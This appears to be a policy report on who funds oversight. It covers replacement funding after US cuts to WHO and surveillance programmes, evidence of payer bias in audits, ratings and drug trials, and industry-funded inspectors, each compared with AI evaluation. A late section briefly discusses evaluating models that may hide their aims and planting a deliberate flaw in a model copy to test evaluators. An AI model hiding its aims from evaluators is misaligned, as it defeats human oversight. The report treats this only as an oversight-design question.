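WHO had planned a core budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, but in May 2025 its members approved $4.2 billion, 21% less. WHO had about 9,400 staff at the start of 2025. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 staff had left by 13 March 2026, 1,232 of them because WHO abolished their posts.

The American withdrawal explains only part of WHO's budget cut. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025) describes a global financial crisis that the withdrawal made worse. Health Policy Watch's *African Nations Ask WHO for Increased Funding* reports that WHO's independent oversight committee attributed an 18% fall in available financing to cuts by the United States and other donors. The 21% budget cut is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the American withdrawal.

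The lost American dues had been a large part of the money WHO could spend as it chose. In March 2025 WHO had 96% of the funding for its 2024–25 core budget, including expected gifts, yet it was $317 million short for salaries because it could not use earmarked money to cover them. Donors' earmarks also favoured some kinds of work. Programmes to widen access to health care had 108% of their planned funding, but those for health emergencies, which include detecting outbreaks, had only 62%.

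WHO keeps a contingency fund for the first days of an outbreak, before donors have responded. The United States had given it about $50 million since 2015, making it the second-largest contributor. In 2025 the fund received $10.6 million, nearly half of it from Norway, according to WHO. By May 2026, with Ebola spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the fund held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million.

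The end of the DHS contract cut off 23 planned or ongoing surveys, according to Our World in Data figures cited in bne IntelliNews' *USAID funding cuts have disrupted crucial Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). Some had not started, and others had finished their fieldwork but not the remaining steps. FEWS NET published one report in the five months its website was down, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*.

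The damage to the measles network is harder to see, because a laboratory can stay open with fewer supplies and slower transport. The WHO Foundation (2025), a charity that raises money for WHO's work, appealed in May 2025 for $3.6 million to keep 20 priority laboratories running and to support 22 high-risk African countries. The appeal shows where WHO expected trouble, but not how many laboratories stopped testing. The losses of staff, surveys and reports also do not show how many outbreaks went unnoticed, and reduced surveillance makes that harder to find out.

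### Who paid instead

The fastest large replacement was for the household surveys. In July 2025, five months after USAID's support ended, the Gates Foundation made a three-year grant. PRB reports that Gates gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $4 million. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and the programme had released six new datasets in six months. The two gifts come to about $14 million a year, or 30% of the USAID contract's value of about $47 million a year. This comparison leaves out what host countries, the World Bank and others pay towards individual surveys, some of which they were already paying before 2025.

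WHO's members approved a 20% rise in dues in May 2025, which should bring in $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. The increase would replace roughly 70% of the lost American dues, which were about $130 million a year, but none of the larger voluntary contributions. Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* reported a further $170 million in pledges for 2026–27, apparently including $50 million a year from China. Together, the dues increase and the pledges would provide $350 million over two years, or 37% of the $958 million WHO had expected from the United States for 2024–25. If none of the pledges are paid, the share falls to 19%.

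China pledged much more, $500 million over five years, according to Caixin Global's *$500 Million Pledge Makes China Top WHO Donor After U.S. Withdrawal* (2025). If China paid $100 million every year, the replaced share would rise to about 47%. But the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that there was still no record of any payment 17 months after the pledge. Liu (2026), in *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*, found that China had become the largest payer of dues but that its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025.

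The WHO Foundation raised $2 million for the measles network in 2025, a quarter of the laboratories' previous annual cost. ELMA, a private foundation, had offered to match gifts up to $2 million. The WHO Foundation estimates that the network and WHO's measles and rubella programme together cost $22 million a year, of which the gifts covered 9%.

FEWS NET came back because the United States started funding it again. Parts of it resumed in April 2025, the website returned at the end of June, and staff expected to cover all the previous countries again by October, according to NPR (2025).

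| Work | American money per year before the cuts | New money per year from others | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | $479 million | $90 million in dues, $175 million with pledges | 19–37% |
| Household surveys | $47 million | $14 million | 30% |
| Measles and rubella laboratories | $8 million | $2 million | 25% |
| FEWS NET | Paid by USAID | None; the State Department took over | Not applicable |

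For the three that needed new payers, others had replaced between a fifth and just over a third of the American money by late 2026. WHO accounts for most of the total, and much of its budget pays for things other than surveillance. The calculation counts new gifts but does not subtract other donors' cuts from the same period, so the net replacement was smaller. In May 2026 WHO was still $420 million short of its reduced core budget, having secured about 71% of the $5.3 billion it originally planned to spend.

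### The stake and the government's view of it

The measles network looks like an easy case for Olson's theory. It cost the United States little more than two cents per inhabitant a year, and the CDC evidently thought it worth the money for a quarter of a century. When the government decided to stop paying for it, measles cases were rising in the United States, so the country's stake was at least as large as before.

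The government's view of that stake had changed. The US health department, HHS (2026), said that the country carried a "disproportionate share" of WHO's costs, averaging about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. This is a complaint about the exploitation of the great by the small, and withdrawing because of it resembles the costly protest of the high-stake players in Reuben and Riedl's experiment.

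Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, accused WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan in late 2019 about the illness in Wuhan. A government that thinks an agency does its job badly can reasonably conclude that it isn't getting the safety it pays for. That might justify leaving WHO or forcing it to reform, but it doesn't explain why the same government ended the household surveys.

A country's stake in global health surveillance changes slowly, but its government's support for it can change after any election. In 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO, in 2021 it reversed that decision, and in 2025 it gave notice again. Even apart from these decisions, its payments to WHO varied from $163 million to $816 million a year over a decade, according to KFF.

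The US government has resumed paying for FEWS NET. In its relaunch announcement, FEWS NET (2025) noted that it helps the government decide how much food to buy from American farmers, purchases that came to $2.1 billion in 2023. This private benefit gave the government a reason to restore FEWS NET that it didn't have for the measles laboratories.

In August 2026, however, after its funding had been restored, FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a briefing on food needs. The government had cut aid to all three, and about 6.5 million people in Somalia were acutely short of food. The State Department told NPR that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities" (*Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down*, 2026). Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official and a critic of the administration, thinks the government didn't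 want its own forecasters to document the damage from its cuts. The department promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September, but FEWS NET had also published nothing on Gaza since the autumn of 2025.

### Why others were slow to step in

The measles laboratories cost $8 million a year, which dozens of governments could easily have afforded. After the United States, the usual payer, withdrew, a charity ended up asking for donations. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that nobody was obviously best placed to take over.

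The household surveys show which parts of global health surveillance others will support. Work with local benefits is easy to fund, because a country that pays for its own survey gets data about its own people.

The DHS platform is harder to fund, as the theory of impure public goods predicts. It consists of the technical standards, quality checks and free data access that make countries' surveys comparable, and it depends on the Gates Foundation and a few other donors. The foundation's Jacob Adetunji said it had had limited success attracting other donors, and the foundation's grant ends in 2028.

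Hardly anyone had prepared for the United States to leave. ICF did not ask for partners to build backups of the survey archive until May 2026, 15 months after the funding ended. A UN task force on the future of such surveys will not report on long-term solutions until March 2027. Models of crowding out imply that others will give more once a large payer stops, but they leave out the years it takes to build an organisation that can do the work. Hegemonic stability theory is more accurate on this point.

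### Whether the shock brought out new contributors

Some of the evidence is more hopeful. Dozens of donors gave to WHO for the first time in 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO says still needs another US$1bil for next budget* (2025), its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that November that WHO had secured 75% of its next budget, more than at the same stage of any earlier two-year cycle. However, that budget had been reduced, and the amount secured was only about 59% of the original one.

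The rise in dues is the strongest part of this case, because members have to pay dues every year and WHO can spend the money where it is needed. In PINA's *Global health systems at risk as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* (2026), Tedros credits the increase with sparing WHO a worse financial shock. The American withdrawal may have made governments readier to vote for the 2025 step, but according to WHO, members had already agreed in 2022 to raise dues in steps until they cover half the core budget by 2030–31. Dues covered 16% of it in 2020–21. The earlier agreement fits Keohane's argument that institutions built while a leader is still paying can survive the leader's departure.

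Most other large donors have not increased their support for global health as the United States has withdrawn. Think Global Health's *After U.S. Retreat, Europe Recasts Its Role in Global Health* notes that Germany pledged an extra €10 million to WHO while cutting its overall aid budget. Argentina has also left WHO. In November 2026 a senior WHO official presented estimates that health aid could fall by 2030 to 55% below its pandemic peak, according to UA.News' *By 2030, health assistance could fall 55% from the pandemic peak*. Some of that fall comes from the end of emergency Covid-19 spending.

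Two years is a short time, and members will not vote on the next rise in dues until May 2027. If they keep to their schedule, WHO could become less dependent on any one country than it was before 2025, though with a smaller budget.

### Where AI oversight differs

Much of the American money was aid that paid for data about people in other countries, and American taxpayers saw little direct benefit. A government that tests AI models is usually testing products its own citizens use, which should make the spending easier to defend, although national AI institutes are also vulnerable to changes of government.

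WHO could also raise dues because it already had members, a formula for dividing the bill and a penalty for not paying. AI oversight has no comparable body, so a gap of the same size would probably take longer to fill. The sums could be larger too. Anthropic and Accenture have each planned investments that average at least $200 million a year, whereas donors have replaced less than a third of a survey contract worth $47 million a year.

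AI oversight has one advantage over famine forecasting. Somalia cannot pay for its own famine forecasts, but the companies that need overseeing are rich, and a government could make them pay for oversight through a levy.

For AI oversight, access is a greater difficulty than funding. Household surveys and laboratory testing can continue with a new funder, but AI evaluators examine models that developers own. If a developer stops paying and also withdraws access, a foundation can take over the evaluators' salaries but cannot restore their access.

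## Field trials and reviews on whether the payer sways the finding

Even if a large stakeholder keeps paying for oversight, its money may change what the overseers report. This payer bias can arise in four ways. The payer may choose the question, for example by commissioning tests for help with biological weapons but none on political lobbying. The payer may choose an assessor with a reputation for leniency. The assessor may soften the finding to keep a client. Or the payer may block publication of an unwelcome result.

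Researchers have measured several of these effects in pollution control, bond rating and medicine, where they could compare the results different payers got from the same kind of assessment.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

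Under the existing rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

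Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By lot, 233 got a new system and 240 stayed with the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
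3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges checked a random fifth of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

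Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The table compares the auditors' readings with the back-checks for all pollutants, using the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
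| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. These auditors placed almost three quarters of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant complies without looking suspiciously clean. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of plants in that range, against 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

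About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four researchers belong to, reports a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were real, because the plants had a record of violations.

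The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a severe penalty was likely. Similarly, an honest evaluation of an AI model may achieve little if nobody can penalise the developer.

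### Paying the auditor and choosing the auditor

The trial changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer having the plants pay. The researchers thought their sample was too small to test each change separately.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system, so the difference was not simply a result of the new system attracting better auditors.

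The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the change. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the old practice, while the new fee brought in only about 21,000 more. An auditor who expected no checks would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

Some evidence suggests that checks and bonuses mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too. Both findings are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign either change at random.

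Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted repeat business would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and a randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low still couldn't afford to take the samples. The old system had limited how long an auditor could stay with one plant, and that clearly wasn't enough.

The regulator adopted random assignment and back-checks across Gujarat on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, which supported the study. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official has any say. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed cost for the audit, whereas in the trial the money came from the pool. Gujarat's scheme is a model for making companies fund their own oversight without letting them choose who does it, but the trial did not test this version.

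Adoption also depended on unusual conditions. 3ie credits court supervision of pollution control, citizen activism, wide agreement that the old audits had failed, and the regulator's involvement from the start. In AI, the developers and evaluators who would have to accept a similar reform are still negotiating terms with one another.

### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, and later the companies issuing the bonds did. Moody's made the switch in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties.

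*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did until it switched from charging investors to charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

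Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

This comparison shows that ratings rose when the issuer paid, but not which agency was right before 1974. S&P might have been too harsh. The pattern across bonds makes that less likely, since an agency correcting its own harshness would have no reason to raise ratings only for its most lucrative clients.

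More recent studies come closer to measuring accuracy. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang, who found that one rating agency's internal monitoring staff judged bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

Making the users pay does not remove the bias, however. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Rules require some investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so these investors gain from a generous rating on a risky bond. A similar problem could arise if governments, rather than developers, paid AI evaluators and wanted a model cleared for their own use.

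An evaluator's owners can sway its findings as much as its clients can. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's was more favourable than S&P to companies in which those two had invested. An AI evaluator whose main backer holds shares in a developer could have the same problem, even if it takes no money from that developer.

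### Why sponsored drug trials look good

Medicine has by far the most evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, pooled 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. These papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

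Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the finding on whether products worked and low for the finding on overall conclusions. For side effects, the review had only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

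Sponsored studies matched other studies on how they assigned patients to treatments and followed them up, and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results 83% as often as other studies' conclusions did.

One reason bias survives good methods is that reviewers check the quality of each trial separately. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of its drug against an equally good rival, and by chance its drug wins five and loses five. If the company publishes all the wins and one of the losses, readers see five wins in six trials, and every published trial passes the quality check. Companies can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo,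 another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug.

The Cochrane figures also have a possible innocent explanation, because companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials of exactly the same combinations of antidepressants or antipsychotics under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

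Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom found a larger effect in industry-funded trials alone, where rival companies have opposite interests in the result. Differences in dose, trial length or patient characteristics did not explain the effect, although a sponsor could have influenced details that Oostrom couldn't observe. Adding unpublished trials to the data removed most of the effect.

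Sponsors therefore influenced the findings of these trials mainly through publication, with little sign that they falsified results. In Gujarat, by contrast, many auditors invented the readings. A likely reason for the difference is that drug regulators and rivals examine trials closely, while Gujarat's regulator had more or less stopped reading the audits.

The size of the bias varies by field. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies paid for entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding. The evidence is less consistent in surgery. Of 11 studies listed in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, five found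 that sponsored research was more favourable and six did not, though most of the 11 had not searched for trials systematically.

### Steering the question

A funder can also shape what the public learns without influencing any results. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of conditions such as obesity and diabetes, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if all of those studies were sound, readers would come away thinking more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

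Measuring how far the sponsors changed the research agenda would require the same figures for research with other funding. Sponsors may also have picked scientists who already wanted to study exercise. But the company's motive is clear enough, and the effect would be the same either way.

The Gujarat trial provides no evidence on whether payers influence which questions get asked, because the regulator had fixed the list of pollutants for every plant. AI has no such list, so a back-check would only confirm that the evaluator had correctly answered the question the payer chose. The gaps in FEWS NET's famine reporting suggest that governments can also limit which questions get asked.

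### Remedies with evidence and remedies without

| Channel | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Someone other than the payer sets the list | Gujarat had a fixed list under both systems, so the trial has no comparison |
| Choice of assessor | Random assignment | Duflo and colleagues' trial, as part of a package |
| The finding | Flat fee from a pool, surprise back-checks, pay for accuracy | The same package |
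| The finding | Users pay instead of the company under assessment | Jiang and colleagues found lower ratings when investors paid; Fazeli found bias towards investors |
| Publication | Registering a study before it starts | Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after 2005 |

A committee of medical journal editors introduced the rule on registration, refusing from 2005 to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The sponsorship effect was also smaller for registered trials than for unregistered ones. Other rules and attitudes changed in the same years, so registration may not be the only cause. An AI evaluator could similarly announce, before testing a model, which tests it will run and when it will publish. This would help little if its contract let the developer block publication.

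Several familiar safeguards have much less support. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress declined. Duflo and colleagues also list an SEC rule limiting what other services auditors can sell their clients, and a 2008 agreement under which rating agencies receive their fees upfront. They knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

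In their public letter, AI researchers asked for limits on evaluators' business and pay that resemble these American rules. The limits would still let a developer choose its evaluator, a freedom that Gujarat took away.

Random assignment would be harder in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 audit firms working at any one time, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and there are only a handful of developers to assign them to. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. But they also cite psychological research arguing that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, which is a risk of long assignments. Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, so their honesty under the new system is weak evidence that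 evaluators would stay honest after months inside a company.

### What nobody can measure twice

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because an engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Some AI evaluations can be repeated too. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 out of 100 hacking tasks, a second evaluator with access to the same version can run the tasks again. A study like Oostrom's would also be possible if developers gave evaluators with different funders equal access to the same model.

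Much of what society wants to know about AI cannot be settled by a second measurement. Honest experts can disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims or how likely it is to cause a disaster. A bond rating can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repays or defaults, but an estimate that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening may never be checked, so nobody can pay evaluators according to its accuracy. Evaluators have the most room to please the payer on these questions.

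One possible substitute is a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could apply this to AI by having a developer train a copy of a model to misbehave in a particular way, then asking an evaluator to examine it. An evaluator that failed to report the flaw would be either unskilled or unwilling to report it, and in both cases the regulator would have reason to hire someone else. But the method covers only flaws that somebody has thought of planting, and an evaluator that suspects a test may be more candid than usual.

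## Case histories of industry bodies funded by their members

Gujarat's factories pay for audits because a court and a regulator make them. Elsewhere, companies have set up and paid for their own inspectors, usually after an accident or scandal at one company hurt the others. Lawyers call an organisation that sets and checks rules for its own industry a self-regulatory body. Large companies readily pay for associations that lobby for them, but are harder to persuade to pay for checks that might go against them.

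### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year the American utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect those plants, alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

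An older edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes this commitment to the utilities' recognition that each one's actions affect all the others. Suppose a small utility could spend $5 million on a repair that cuts its chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand. If the accident would cost that utility $2 billion, the repair is worth only $2 million to it, so it won't make the repair. If the accident would also cost the other utilities $20 billion in shutdowns and stricter rules, the repair is worth $20 million to them, and they gain from paying an inspector who can get it done. The utilities with the most reactors gain the most, because spending more on their own plants doesn't protect them from the effects of another utility's accident.

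INPO's inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant every few years. If they find a serious gap, they write up an "area for improvement". Between visits, INPO collects data on everything from single components to the number of incidents. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, explains that a utility can compare its own reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

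INPO also rates each plant but keeps the ratings from the public. Once a year it presents them to the utilities' chief executives at a private conference. An executive with a badly rated plant has to face peers whose businesses the plant puts at risk and who know enough about reactors to recognize a poor excuse.

Secrecy helps the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because plant staff speak more freely to its inspectors when newspapers and lawyers won't read the answers. But people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports that INPO had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in confidence, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The public benefits from INPO's work through safer plants, but cannot use the findings to judge INPO or the NRC.

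Peer pressure was not always enough to change how a plant was run. INPO had privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. Early in 1988 INPO sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left within months. The company had a much stronger reason to listen to INPO's detailed criticism once its plant had stopped earning money.

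Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of these changes, treats INPO as a surprising success. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so avoiding shutdowns offsets some of what members pay INPO.

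INPO's contribution to the improvement is uncertain, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. INPO and the NRC can both miss problems. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold in the pressure.

New companies are less keen to join. Of the nine in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hopes to join, while Aalo Atomics told Camacho it was too early to commit because the NRC had not decided how to oversee very small reactors. A company that has never run a reactor has less to lose from an industry-wide shutdown. INPO says it is working or talking with most of the leading newcomers, so their reluctance may fade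 as they start building.

Meanwhile the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Private oversight is crowding out public oversight, which is dangerous because INPO's influence rests partly on the NRC. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) describes a discussion whose participants warned that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence, and suggested that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator.

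### Chemical manufacturers

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant's majority owner was an American company, Union Carbide. Canadian chemical producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. The association already charged its members dues that rose with their sales. It now required them to follow codes on matters such as accidents and pollution, and to report their own progress. It did not require outside checks of those reports, and it did not use its power to expel members who fell short.

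In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could follow thousands of plants, owned by members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from its size and type of business. The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and more polluting than similar companies. After joining, they cut their releases no faster than non-members did, and in some estimates they improved more slowly.

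In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimate that membership of the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Yet their companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), estimates that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. Both estimates depend on statistical adjustments for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

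If both are right, shared reputation probably explains the difference. A major accident makes headlines and hurts every chemical company, as Bhopal did, whereas few people notice when one plant releases slightly more solvent than it should. A member could use the programme's name to improve its image while leaving the costly work on pollution to others. These results describe the programme at its weakest, before the association began to require outside certification in 2005.

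### Securities dealers

American securities dealers had a self-regulatory body with far more power. After the crash of 1929 and the scandals that followed, Congress passed a law in 1938 that let dealers police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Since 1983 nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has had to belong. The association could fine members or put them out of business by expelling them.

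The NASD also ran the Nasdaq stock market, and the large dealers who made their money there strongly influenced the NASD. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many of the most heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. A customer who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid at least $125 more than with a gap of an eighth.

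After an investigation, the SEC reported in August 1996 that dealers had coordinated their quotes and that some had harassed competitors who offered better prices. Dealers had also reported trades late and refused to honour prices they had advertised. The SEC found that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules against them, partly because dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. The NASD had already begun to separate its regulatory work from the market and to give people from outside the industry more say.

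In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA charges members according to their revenue, number of brokers and amount of trading. Under the revenue charge in its by-laws during the 2010s, a firm with revenue of $25 million paid about $30,000, or 0.12%, while a firm with $1 billion paid about $450,000, or 0.045%, though FINRA has since raised its rates. The smaller firm paid a larger share of its revenue, the reverse of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. This is possible because small firms have to belong.

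FINRA is stricter than the old NASD but is no substitute for a regulator. Its examiners missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, as did the SEC's. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role alongside public oversight but cannot replace it.

### Boiler owners

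Users of a dangerous technology have also paid for inspections. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The association became the first of the TÜVs, German inspection organisations that now also check cars and medical devices.

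An exploding boiler destroys its owner's building, so each member had a private reason to pay, regardless of the reputation of boilers in general. Members also had no reason to want a lenient inspector, because they were not selling the boilers.

Banks, hospitals and other companies that buy AI could similarly pool money to test it. They would want to know about faults that a developer might prefer to play down. But AI customers usually see only a model's answers, so they can't give inspectors the full access that boiler owners could. Customers also have little reason to pay for research on harms that fall on other people, such as a developer's growing political influence.

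### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It was founded at a time of government attention to AI, not in response to an AI accident. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) presents the Forum's research fund as part of how its members would meet voluntary commitments they had made at the White House.

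Each of the six companies has one seat on the board, and most board members work on policy or government affairs. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund the Forum. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages $500,000 per company, but the report doesn't break revenue down by member.

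Koivula and Tlaie put each leading AI company's yearly capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion. The average fee is less than 0.003% of the lower figure. The Forum's total revenue for 2025 would cover less than a week of Anthropic's planned spending on its work with Accenture.

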